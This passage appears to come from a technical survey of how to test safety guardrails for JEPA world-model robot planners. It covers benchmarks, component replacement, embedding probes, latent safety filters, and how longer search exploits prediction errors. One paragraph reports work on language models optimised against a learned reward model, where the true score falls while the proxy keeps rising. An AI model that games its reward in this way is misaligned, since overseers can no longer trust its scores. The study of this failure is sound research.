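The tasks released with the JEPA planners are the obvious place to start. In Wall and TwoRoom, a dot moves from one room to another through a door. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and in Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube. None of these tasks includes a hazard, so the tester has to add a forbidden zone. In TwoRoom, every route goes through the same door, so the zone has to lie in front of the door with enough room for the dot to go around it. In Cube, the zone can be a square of table between the cube and its target, much like the kitchen example.

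TwoRoom is also useful for debugging because the picture depends only on where the dot is. A tester can render the dot at every position and inspect the embedding and cost there. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this on a grid of points 4 pixels apart and found places far from the goal that the cost wrongly rated as near it.

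Safety Gymnasium already has simulated robots that drive to a goal among hazards such as forbidden zones and obstacles. It returns a safety cost separately from the reward. Researchers have used it for SafeDreamer, an agent that learns from imagined experience. The layouts are random by default, so a tester would have to select or build layouts with a hazard on the shortest route to the goal.

AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind released in 2017, is a set of small puzzles on a grid. Each puzzle has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that reflects what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't get it back out. Trapping the box doesn't change the reward, but it lowers the hidden score. Similarly, a guardrail might cover only the plate while the tester also watches the glass. But the images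 are just a few coloured squares and the agent moves one cell at a time, so a planner built for camera images and continuous movements would need a new model and a modified search.

VParkBench, which *JEPA-Shield* introduced, has the most realistic hazards for a planner of this kind. A car, or a tractor with a trailer, must park without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area, and the trailer must not jackknife. The simulator labels the unsafe area and the smallest clearance in each scene. The benchmark has three settings with 96 test scenarios each, half forward and half reverse. One setting is a real 12-space car park that the developers reconstructed from video with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The full tasks may be too long for a plain JEPA planner, since LeWM with its original search completed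 none of them in the two non-photorealistic settings. Testing such a planner's guardrail would need shorter routes.

The 2026 library *stable-worldmodel* provides environments and the tools to test world models in them. Its first version, described in *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), had 16 environments with 6 to 17 adjustable properties each, while the code released with DINO-WM had four environments and PLDM's had two, with no adjustable properties in either. The library runs DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWM with the same planners. Each planner scores plans by calling a single cost function, so a tester can add a guardrail there, or swap in a true one, without changing the search. Maes and colleagues use success rate as the main measure, so a tester would have to add the violation count.

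In the table, every environment gives access to the true state except the Atari games in *stable-worldmodel*, whose internals the library can't always reach.

| Environment | Built-in hazard | Pictures | Hazard on the shortest route | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, TwoRoom | None | Simple drawing from above | Tester adds a zone in front of the door | Adjustable; TwoRoom recordings last 101 steps |
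| PushT | None | Simple drawing from above | Tester adds a zone between block and target | Adjustable; published tests use goals up to 100 steps away |
| Cube | None | Computer-drawn robot arm | Tester adds a zone between cube and target | As for PushT |
| Safety Gymnasium | Forbidden zones and obstacles, with a separate cost | Computer-drawn scenes | Only in some random layouts | Adjustable |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Several, scored by a hidden measure | Coloured squares | Yes, in several puzzles | Short, on small grids |
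| VParkBench | Collision, leaving the area, jackknifing | Drawings and a reconstructed car park | Hazards surround the goal | Published plans look 5 to 6 seconds ahead |
| *stable-worldmodel* | Tester adds a violation count | Adjustable colour, shape and lighting | Depends on the task | Adjustable |

TwoRoom is the easiest place to get the method working, but Cube is a better test of the kitchen problem because it involves contact with an object. With VParkBench, the tester wouldn't have to invent hazards, but its developers were still waiting for a legal review before releasing it.

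### Replacing one part at a time

Suppose the guardrail fails in 20% of runs. To find the cause, the tester replaces one learned part with the simulator's true version, reruns the same planner from the same starting states, and measures how far the violation rate falls.

The predictor is the easiest part to replace. For each plan in the search, the simulator copies the current state, carries out the actions and draws the resulting images. The learned encoder turns these images into embeddings, and the learned cost scores them as usual. You et al. did this for LeWM, applying the cost to the final image. One search needs 9,000 simulations, so they limited the experiment to 100 start-goal pairs and one random seed.

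The encoder is harder to replace, because its true version is the list of positions and velocities, which a predictor trained on embeddings can't read. The tester has to train a second predictor and a second cost on the true state. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares models trained in these two ways, including versions of LeWM that take images and versions that take true states. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the encoder's effect, because the new predictor may be better or worse than the old one for unrelated reasons.

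Calculating the true cost also requires positions, but the learned predictor outputs an embedding. One solution is to encode images of many known states in advance, find the state whose embedding is nearest to the prediction, and calculate the clearance in that state. If the predicted embedding isn't close to that of any real image, the resulting clearance means little, and the tester should record a prediction error instead.

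The following numbers are invented. They give the share of runs with a violation for every combination of true and learned parts.

| Parts replaced by their true versions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Predictor | 8% |
| Encoder | 17% |
| Cost | 10% |
| Predictor and encoder | 3% |
| Predictor and cost | 4% |
| Encoder and cost | 5% |
| All three | 0% |

If the tester replaces the predictor, then the encoder, then the cost, the violation rate falls from 20% to 8%, 3% and 0%. The predictor seems responsible for 12 percentage points, the encoder for 5 and the cost for 3. If the tester replaces them in reverse order, the rate falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and 0%, and the cost seems responsible for 10 points and the predictor for only 5.

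The order matters because some violations need two errors at once. Suppose the predictor places the gripper a little too far from the plate and the probe then adds another centimetre. Correcting either error may be enough for the guardrail to catch the plan, so the tester will attribute the violation to whichever part they replace first. Other violations disappear only when both parts are right. In the table, the true predictor alone removes 12 points and the true encoder alone removes 3, but together they remove 17.

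A fairer division averages each part's contribution over all six possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left(\text{rate before replacing } i-\text{rate after replacing } i\right)$$

This is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here it assigns 9 of the 20 points to the predictor, 4 to the encoder and 7 to the cost. Calculating it requires testing all eight combinations, which takes a lot of computation. An engineer who has time to repair only one part should look at the single replacements instead, since those show what each repair would achieve alone.

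The last row is a check on the experiment. When every part is true and the final plan is subject to a hard constraint, the violation rate should be zero. If it isn't, either the code has a bug or the violations happen between the steps that the constraint checks. If the planner uses a penalty instead of a constraint, some violations may remain.

### What replacement has already found

Researchers have so far used this method mainly to explain why planners miss their goals, and the results confirm that the order matters. On TwoRoom with goals 75 steps away, replacing LeWM's predictor with the simulator lowered its success rate from 24% to 19%, which on its own would suggest that prediction errors did no harm. But You and colleagues also tried a different cost, which measures the distance to the goal along a chain of similar training images instead of in a straight line through the embedding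 space. This cost follows the real distance much more closely, though it isn't the simulator's true cost. With it, replacing the predictor raised success from 94% to 100%. Accurate predictions probably lowered success under the old cost because that cost has false low points far from the goal, which a planner reaches more reliably when its predictions are accurate.

Gao et al. also replaced LeWM's predictor and got a similar result, with success falling from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and rising from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube. They blamed the search, because in 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom runs and 127 of the 139 failed Cube runs, the planner hadn't sampled a plan that reached the goal at either point they checked. You et al. blamed the cost function, because sampling four times as many plans raised success by at most 3.2 points, while the new cost function solved every TwoRoom problem when they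 combined it with true predictions.

The two explanations can be reconciled, because CEM samples around the plans that scored best, so a misleading cost also misdirects the search. If an experiment never changes the cost, the result will look like a search failure, and Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the original cost and budget. In a guardrail test, the tester should log whether the search ever sampled a safe plan that reached the goal. If it did and the robot carried out an unsafe plan anyway, the planner scored the plans wrongly. If it didn't, the tester has to change the cost and the search separately to find out which one caused the failure.

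A version that needs less compute keeps the list of plans fixed. Min and colleagues took 300 plans from the end of LeWM's search, ran them all in the simulator from the same state, and scored each one twice, first with the predicted embedding and then with the embedding of the actual outcome. They compared each ranking with the ranking by true distance to the goal, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the correlation rose from 0.46 with predicted embeddings to 0.98 with actual ones, so most of the error came from prediction. On PushT it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On Cube it stayed near zero even with the actual outcomes, so a perfect predictor wouldn't have helped, and the problem was in the embedding or in how the cost function compared embeddings. *PhyLatent* (2026) applies the same comparison to individual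 failures on Cube, restoring the simulator to the point where the planner chose badly.

For a guardrail, the tester would compare clearances instead of distances to the goal and count the "false safe" plans that the model predicts are safe but that break the rule in the simulator. Wang and colleagues recommend such a test, though they found no agreed protocol for it in the work they surveyed. A fixed list needs 300 simulations per starting state instead of 9,000. But it can't show where the search would have gone with a better predictor or cost, so the final attribution still needs the full replacement.

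*Understanding the limits of latent world models* instead starts with a planner for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, in which the model and the encoder are both exact, and then adds random noise to one or the other. This measures how much harm errors in each part can do when everything else is correct. Random noise may do less harm than a trained network's errors, though, because a network makes the same error every time the search returns to the same plan.

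### False alarms and blind spots

Errors in the test itself can cause violations in the simulator. In the released Wall data, for example, the stored positions disagree with the images, and Tian and colleagues found that the planner exploited the resulting error. Suppose the kitchen's training labels similarly gave the clearance as 4 centimetres in images where it was really 2. A probe could learn these labels perfectly and still let the gripper touch the plate. The tester would see the guardrail fail under search, although the cause was the labels rather than the architecture. Before the first run, the tester should put the gripper in several known positions, render the images and compare the stored labels with the true values. If the labels are wrong, the test is worth running both before and after correcting them, because real robot data will contain mistakes too.

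A subtler problem is that differences in rendering can make the wrong plan look closest to the goal. If the goal picture has different lighting from the simulator's images, part of the distance between their embeddings comes from the lighting rather than the robot. Min and colleagues avoided this on Reacher by drawing the goal with the same software settings as the outcomes. To check whether a painted hazard interferes with the encoder, the tester can put the same red square in scenes where no rule applies to it. If the robot also starts failing its ordinary task there, the colour is disrupting the encoder, and the violations are weak evidence about the guardrail.

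This matters especially for V-JEPA 2-AC, whose predictor learned from video of a real arm. A simulated arm may look different enough to make the predictor less accurate. The tester can film a real arm making a few harmless movements, reproduce them in the simulator, and compare the prediction errors on the real and simulated images. If the errors are much larger in the simulator, the tester should improve the simulated images or retrain the predictor on them before testing any guardrail.

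A simulator also leaves things out. Wang and colleagues list sensor faults, contact details, motor delays and the way people adapt to a robot. These omissions are hardest to notice when the world model was trained on the same simulator. If the simulator never lets a mug slip from the gripper, the model will learn that mugs never slip, and both will predict success for a plan that would spill coffee in a real kitchen.

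Simulated results are therefore stronger evidence against a guardrail than for it. If a planner breaks its rule even in a simple world with correct labels and familiar images, its design does not guarantee safety. But it might follow the rule throughout the simulation and still break it with a real mug, a slow motor or a person reaching across the counter.

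## Checking that the embedding records the hazard

Before running any search, a tester can check whether the embedding records the hazard at all. If it doesn't, neither a larger penalty weight nor a hard constraint will help. The check needs only labelled observations, so it takes far less work than replacing parts of the planner one at a time.

### Why training can leave a hazard out

Systems such as LeWM train the encoder and predictor together, and their loss falls when the next embedding becomes easier to predict. An encoder with limited capacity can therefore lower the loss by dropping whatever it can't predict. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues trained encoders on videos of three dots, one of which stood still while another followed the agent's actions. The JEPA encoders recorded only the still dot. An encoder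 trained by inverse dynamics, which infers the action from the embeddings before and after it, recorded the dot that the actions moved but lost the still one. A model trained to reconstruct the image kept both. In the kitchen, a JEPA encoder might lose a hand that reaches quickly across the counter, and an inverse-dynamics encoder might lose the hot plate, which the robot never moves.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) discusses later findings of the same kind. One JEPA kept the slowly changing score of a Pong game and suppressed the ball. In another experiment, a small pattern that stayed fixed within each clip took up most of the embedding, but the encoder ignored the pattern when it changed at random in every frame. So an embedding may still record a small hazard if the hazard is predictable.

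An unpredictable feature can also survive if it helps to predict something else. Levy and colleagues show that an ideally trained encoder picks the set of features *S* that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among the sets that fit in the embedding. *Y_t(S)* stands for the present values of those features, and *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the present values reveal about the next ones. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its colour tells whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop, so an encoder that keeps the cyclist has a reason to keep the light. Levy and colleagues tested this on image sequences with an embedding of only three numbers. A two-valued light changed at random, and with probability *q* it determined which of two pictures would be replaced next. As they raised *q*, probes read the light more accurately from the embedding.

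By this account, the embedding would keep the small red lamp on the hob if the training video showed its consequences, such as water boiling or people pulling their hands back. It is less likely to keep the lamp if it is rarely lit in the video, because a feature can't add more information than its own entropy, which measures how uncertain its value is. A hazard present in 1% of frames has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for something present in half of them, so leaving it out barely affects the loss. The argument applies less directly to V-JEPA 2, because Meta trained its encoder to fill in missing parts of clips and then froze it. Its embeddings are also large, so they have more room for minor features.

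The extra training terms that prevent collapse don't ensure that the embedding records hazards either. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) studied unstable modes, which are directions in which a small disturbance grows unless a controller corrects it, as when a balanced pole starts to tip. They constructed an encoder that keeps only the stable part of the state and rescales it to the bell-shaped distribution that minimizes the anti-collapse term. The predictor is then exact and both terms of the loss are at their minimum, but the embedding contains no information about the unstable part.

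Their experimental results were more encouraging. On CartPole, a simple feedback controller built on a standard JEPA failed in all ten trials, and adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised its success rate to 100%. But the CEM planner balanced the pole in every trial even with the standard model, so the embedding had kept enough information for that planner. With a simulated walking robot, planners using the two standard models moved forward by an average of 0.06 and 0.66 metres, compared with 9.15 metres when the inverse-dynamics loss was added. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves a more favourable result for an objective that also rewards high-entropy embeddings, which keep all the information in the state that helps predict transitions. Both theorems describe ideal minima, so a tester still has to check what a particular encoder learned.

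### What probes have found

Researchers can check what an embedding records by freezing the encoder and training probes to read known quantities from its embeddings. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* used 50,000 embeddings from each environment to train its probes and 5,000 to test them. It follows a protocol from LeWM that uses two kinds of probe. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) explains that a linear probe shows whether a quantity is directly accessible, while a small nonlinear network shows whether it is present in a more tangled form.

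LeWM's embeddings record where things are but not how fast they move. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed the released models on PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom. Linear probes recovered positions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. R² for velocities was about zero on all four tasks. A bigger encoder wouldn't help, because even a sharp still image doesn't show speed. Three frames together do, but linear probes on three embeddings also failed, presumably because the distance objects move between frames is smaller than the error in their decoded positions.

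The gap carries over to LeWM's predictions. Zhang and colleagues changed the damping in the PushT simulator so that motion continued, then ran it twice from identical images but with opposite starting velocities. The true paths ended more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds, while LeWM's predictions separated by less than 1% as much. A guardrail that limits speed near a person therefore couldn't rely on a single LeWM embedding. V-JEPA 2-AC also receives the gripper's position at each frame, so a guardrail could calculate the arm's speed from those positions, but it would need several frames to estimate the speed of a sliding mug.

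An embedding can also record the positions of some parts of a robot better than others. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026) reports probes of two other JEPA models on Reacher's two-jointed arm. Correlations were 0.999 or higher for the fingertip's position but below 0.6 for the joint angles. The probes may be partly responsible, because angles are hard to probe when a full turn looks the same as no turn. If the embedding does record the joint angles poorly, a guardrail could keep the fingertip out of a forbidden zone but let the elbow swing through it.

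The evidence on DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 is less direct. In a simulated maze, Toso and colleagues found that CEM reached 5 of 10 goals with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and 10 of 10 with iBOT, another pretrained image encoder. DINOv2 may have dropped something useful, but the predictor trained on top of it could also explain the difference. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting V-JEPA 2 to its design, which has no decoder to turn embeddings back into pictures. V-JEPA 2's strong results on recognising motion and anticipating human actions show that its embeddings keep a good deal of information about movement, but they don't show whether the embeddings record a lamp on a hob.

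A high probe score is more informative when compared with scores from control encoders. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) made this comparison for a JEPA trained on moving fluids. Two of the controls were trained without real physical motion, one on single frames and the other on artificial motion, yet probes read fluid quantities from them at least as well as from the JEPA. For a guardrail, whether the hazard is readable matters more than why. But if an untrained encoder scores just as well, the hazard is obvious in the image, and the score is not evidence that training preserves it. The trained encoder might still lose a subtler hazard.

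### How to measure what is missing

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) developed a version of the probe test for safety. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the robot's observations don't reveal whether it is currently breaking a rule, from a prediction gap, where a failure is visible once it happens but the model can't reliably predict it.

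To look for an estimation gap, the tester labels each recorded moment safe or unsafe using something more reliable than the embedding, such as the simulator's true state or an extra sensor. The tester then trains a linear probe to output the probability that a moment is unsafe. Kim and colleagues used 80% of their recordings for training, 10% to correct the probe's over- or underconfidence, and 10% for the final measurement. Each recording must go entirely into one group. Zhang and colleagues at first split theirs by frame and got an R² of 0.86 for velocity only because near-identical neighbouring frames were on both sides of the split.

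The score is the share of the uncertainty about safety that the embedding removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}\;\geq\;\frac{H(Y)-H(P,Q)}{H(Y)}$$

*Y* is the label and *X* the observation, which the probe receives as an embedding. *H(Y)* is the entropy of the labels, and *H(P,Q)* is the probe's cross-entropy, a measure of error that is highest for confident mistakes. Suppose the hob is hot in 150 of 1,000 test images. A probe that always answers "cold" is right 85% of the time, even though it ignores the image. *H(Y)* is 0.61 bits, and a probe that gives every image the same 15% chance of being hot also has a cross-entropy of 0.61 bits, so its score is zero. A better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.49 bits scores 0.12 / 0.61, or about 0.2.

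The right-hand side is a lower bound, so a low score has three possible causes: the pictures don't show the hazard, the encoder dropped it, or the probe is too weak to find it. The tester can check for a weak probe by trying a nonlinear one. The tester can also train a separate network directly on the pictures with the same labels. If that network succeeds where every probe fails, the encoder dropped the hazard. If it fails too, the robot probably needs another sensor.

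To test for a prediction gap, the tester gives the world model a few real observations and the actions that followed, and has it predict the later embeddings without further images. A classifier labels the predicted embeddings, and the tester compares those labels with what happened. Kim and colleagues used 3 steps of history and, depending on the task, either predicted 16 steps ahead or used 16 steps in total, including the history.

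### Overheating wax

In the first of two experiments by Kim and colleagues, a Franka robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. The robot could lift the pan straight up but not move it sideways. Its world model was a DreamerV3-type recurrent model, which learns by reconstructing images, so it was not a JEPA. Kim and colleagues trained it on 180 recordings in which people controlled the arm, and used an infrared camera to label overheating. By default, the robot left the pan on the heat. A safety filter learned inside the world model when and how to lift it.

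With colour and infrared cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone it failed in 85% of 20 trials. The probe results had pointed to the problem:

| Task | Input | I(Y;X)/H(Y) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax | Infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
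| Rice | Colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice | Touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice | Both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The colour camera scored 0.870 on accuracy but only 0.626 on balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on safe and unsafe moments so that the more common class can't dominate. A tester who looked only at accuracy might have trusted the colour camera.

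The predictions may explain why the robot left the pan on the heat. The camera-only model missed overheating in 1.8% of test cases, about the same as the two-camera model's 2.0%. But it wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the two-camera model. In one recorded example, it did so while the robot was lifting the pan. If the model predicts the same danger whether the robot lifts the pan or waits, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift it.

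Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The extra training couldn't add heat information to the colour images, so the model's probe score was only 0.15. Its filter still lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but too early and at widely varying temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting cools the wax without learning to tell how hot the wax was. So a low score doesn't prove that a filter will fail, but it is a sign that the timing will be poor.

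The camera-only filter did worse in a simulated version. A vehicle started on a hot patch and had to leave before it overheated, but colour images showed the damage only after it left. The filter learned to stay on the patch, where the images never showed a failure.

### Pouring rice

In the second experiment, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The world model followed the design of DINO-WM but used the newer DINOv3 as its frozen encoder. It is much closer to V-JEPA 2-AC than the wax model was, though its encoder still comes from a different family. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

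As the table shows, the colour camera was enough to recognise a spill, so the estimation gap was negligible. But the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

On held-out recordings, the same camera-only model had missed a spill in only 1.5% of cases. That figure presumably averages over many moments when the bottle was upright or rice was already visible. A tester should therefore report results separately for rollouts that start just before a failure, while it can still be prevented. Kim and colleagues made the camera-only filter safer by recalibrating its threshold, which limited spills to 14% of trials with a full bottle, but the filter then also blocked 82% of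 pours from an empty one.

Neither experiment tested V-JEPA 2, but the wax result should apply to it in part, because any encoder given the same colour images lacks the same information. A better encoder might detect fainter signs of melting and score above 0.221, but it couldn't recover a temperature that has no effect on the image.

### When no monitor can see the danger

Engineers might hope that a missing hazard would at least show up as bad predictions. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that it need not. Their example has two variables:

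$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=c\,x_2+u,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-a\,x_2+b\,x_1$$

The left-hand sides are rates of change over time, and *u* is the action. The encoder keeps *x*₁ and drops *x*₂. One can think of *x*₁ as the position of a pan and *x*₂ as its excess heat. True safety is

$$h=1-x_1-\ell x_2$$

and the system is unsafe when *h* is negative. Now set *c* to zero, so that heat doesn't affect position, and make *a* negative, so that any excess heat feeds on itself.

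In this example, *a* = −1, ℓ = 0.5, and the pan stays still at *x*₁ = 0. If *x*₂ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and *h* is always 1. If *x*₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1*e*ᵗ, and *h* falls below zero after about 3 units of time. The embedding is 0 throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it with zero error. A monitor that reads only embeddings and actions receives identical input in the safe run and the dangerous one, so it must give the same answer in both, whatever its design and however much history it stores.

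LeCun expects engineers to debug errors in the world model, but here the predicted and actual embeddings match perfectly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer would need a thermometer reading or some other measurement that doesn't pass through the encoder.

The impossibility result requires three conditions. The missing variable must leave no trace in the embedding, now or later; it must be unstable; and safety must be able to fall without limit as it grows. If *c* isn't zero, heat slightly affects the pan's motion, and a monitor can work backwards to find it:

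$$x_2=\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{dz}{dt}-u\right)$$

where *z* is the embedding. With *c* = 0.01, however, this multiplies any measurement noise by 100. If *a* is positive, the hidden heat can't run away and stays within a known range. And if safety can fall only so far, a filter can assume the worst and allow for it.

The allowance in these recoverable cases depends on the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of all states that share one embedding, and the defect *D(z)* is how far true safety can drop within the fiber below its value at a chosen reference state. If the guardrail's reading φ(*z*) doesn't exceed the true safety of that reference state, then

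$$h(x)\;\geq\;\phi(z)-D(z)$$

In one example from Mootz and colleagues, the hidden variable is stable and the guardrail reads 0.5. Subtracting the defect of 0.4 shows that true safety is at least 0.1. As they made the hidden variable less stable, true safety fell to zero and then below it, while the reading stayed at 0.5. Errors in the world model require a second margin in addition to the defect.

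A real hotplate has a maximum temperature, so the third condition does not strictly hold in the kitchen. But if the embedding doesn't distinguish hot plates from cold ones, the defect still covers the whole range from cold to burning, and the only safe rule is to treat every plate as hot.

The fiber defect can also separate good encoders from bad ones when prediction error can't. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders on CartPole, where the cart had to stay on its track, and gave half of them an extra loss to keep the cart's position readable. Prediction errors overlapped between the groups and were slightly larger on average with the extra loss, but the median estimated defect was 0.032 with it and 0.803 without it. These encoders received the true state rather than camera images, so the result illustrates how the measure works but doesn't show that it works for systems like V-JEPA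 2.

### Counting how many safe actions a filter must refuse

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and an exact safety function, which a robot's logs rarely contain. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) replace it with the overlap, which they compute by counting logged actions labelled safe or unsafe. They sort these actions into cells, each containing similar embeddings and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

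Suppose the log contains 110 actions in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 |

Cells 2 and 4 contain unsafe actions and 60 of the 100 safe ones, so the overlap is 0.6. To stop every unsafe action in this log, any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells, including the 60 safe actions. A better encoder could prevent this by putting the unsafe actions in cells that contain no safe ones.

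Cell size affects the result, since two unsafe actions in cell 2 were enough to make all 40 safe ones count toward the overlap. Smaller cells tend to lower the overlap, and with one action per cell it would be zero for any encoder. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but an overlap value means little by itself. A trained classifier can also separate actions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

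### Three ways to add safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block. The block's position changed between episodes and was plainly visible in the camera images. The first filter used a classifier on the planner's existing embedding. For the second, they also trained the world model on the safety labels, to favor embeddings that recorded the block. The third used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels and left the world model unchanged. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

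They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

| Measure | Classifier on planner's embedding | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
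| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's embedding had lost almost all information about the block, although the encoder had received pictures of it. The planner was the JEPA of Toso and colleagues, trained with an inverse-dynamics loss that preserves information about what actions can move. The ball's actions don't move the block, so that loss does little to make the encoder keep it. Sobal's inverse-dynamics encoder lost the still dot for the same reason.

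The calibrated filter on this embedding met its 2% target overall but accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The overall rate was lower because the filter could detect wall hazards from the ball's position. Testers should therefore count misses separately for each kind of hazard.

The separate encoder did best on every row of the table, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. With this encoder, 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less with the other filters and 37% with no filter. Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. Mootz and colleagues tried only one training run and one weight for the label loss, so a heavier weight might do better. Kim and colleagues had also trained their wax model on safety labels, but the labels couldn't make up for heat that the colour camera didn't show.

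For V-JEPA 2-AC, a separate safety encoder has the advantage of leaving Meta's frozen encoder and the predictor unchanged. But it takes the current camera image as input, so it can be used to check only the next action. A guardrail that scores a whole imagined plan has to use the predictor's embeddings, and if those embeddings omit the block, the guardrail can't detect a collision five steps ahead. To check whole plans with the safety encoder, the engineers would have to train a second predictor for it, which would introduce its own errors.

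## Checking whether more search produces worse plans

Even if the embedding records the hot plate, the planner can choose a plan whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. LeCun's critics expect this to happen more often the longer the planner searches. A tester can partly check this without building a guardrail, by measuring whether a longer search makes the robot better or worse at reaching its goal.

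### Why a low predicted cost can be a bad sign

The predicted cost of a plan *a* is its true cost plus an error:

$$\hat c(a)=c(a)+\varepsilon(a)$$

The true cost *c* is the cost function's value for the state the robot actually reaches. The error ε is negative when the model underestimates that cost. The planner compares plans only by the sum *c* + ε, so it can choose a plan because its true cost is low or because its error is very negative.

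Suppose CEM compares four plans early in its search, when they still differ a lot, and four more near the end, when it has narrowed its sampling and the plans are similar. Suppose also that the errors are the same both times.

| Plan | Error | True cost, early | Predicted, early | True cost, late | Predicted, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 30 | 27 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| B | +2 | 22 | 24 | 7 | 9 |
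| C | −1 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| D | +1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Early on, the planner picks D, which has the lowest true cost. Near the end it picks A, the worst of the four, because A's predicted cost is now 3 too low, an error that outweighs the differences in true cost. The chosen plan's predicted cost falls from 7 to 4.5, while its true cost rises from 6 to 7.5.

In general, if the true costs of the candidates have a standard deviation of σ_c and their errors an independent one of σ_ε, the part of a difference in predicted cost that is real is on average

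$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

With σ_ε at 3, the real share of a difference in predicted cost is 92% when σ_c is 10, 50% when it is 3, and 10% when it is 1, and the rest is error. But similar plans tend to have similar errors, and an error that all candidates share doesn't affect the choice. The error's share therefore grows only if the true costs converge faster than the errors do. Tian and colleagues measured this for DINO-WM on Wall, the task with the dot and the door, by executing 50 candidates from the same round of CEM. They found that 85% of a difference in predicted cost was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% after 20.

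The number of candidates matters too. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that when *N* candidates hardly differ in reality and their errors follow independent bell curves, the winner looks better than it is by about

$$\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

When σ_ε is 3, the formula gives an error of 6.4 for 10 candidates, 10.1 for 300 and 12.8 for 9,000, so drawing more plans from a fixed set adds error slowly. But CEM samples each round around the highest-scoring plans from the last one instead of drawing from a fixed set. If one of those plans scored well because of an error, the next round searches further around that error. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their formula as something to test on CEM, not as a guarantee.

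A low average prediction error offers little protection against bad plans. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much a JEPA's errors can worsen a planner's results. The limit depends on the prediction error for the worst action rather than on the average error, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A real search may never find the worst action, so the actual effect can be much smaller than the limit.

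James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006, in decision analysis. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in language models. They optimised a model against a learned reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and scored the answers with a second model that stood in for the people. As the optimisation went on, the learned reward kept rising, while the second model's score rose and then fell. The test for planners checks for the same pattern.

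### Executing the plan after every round

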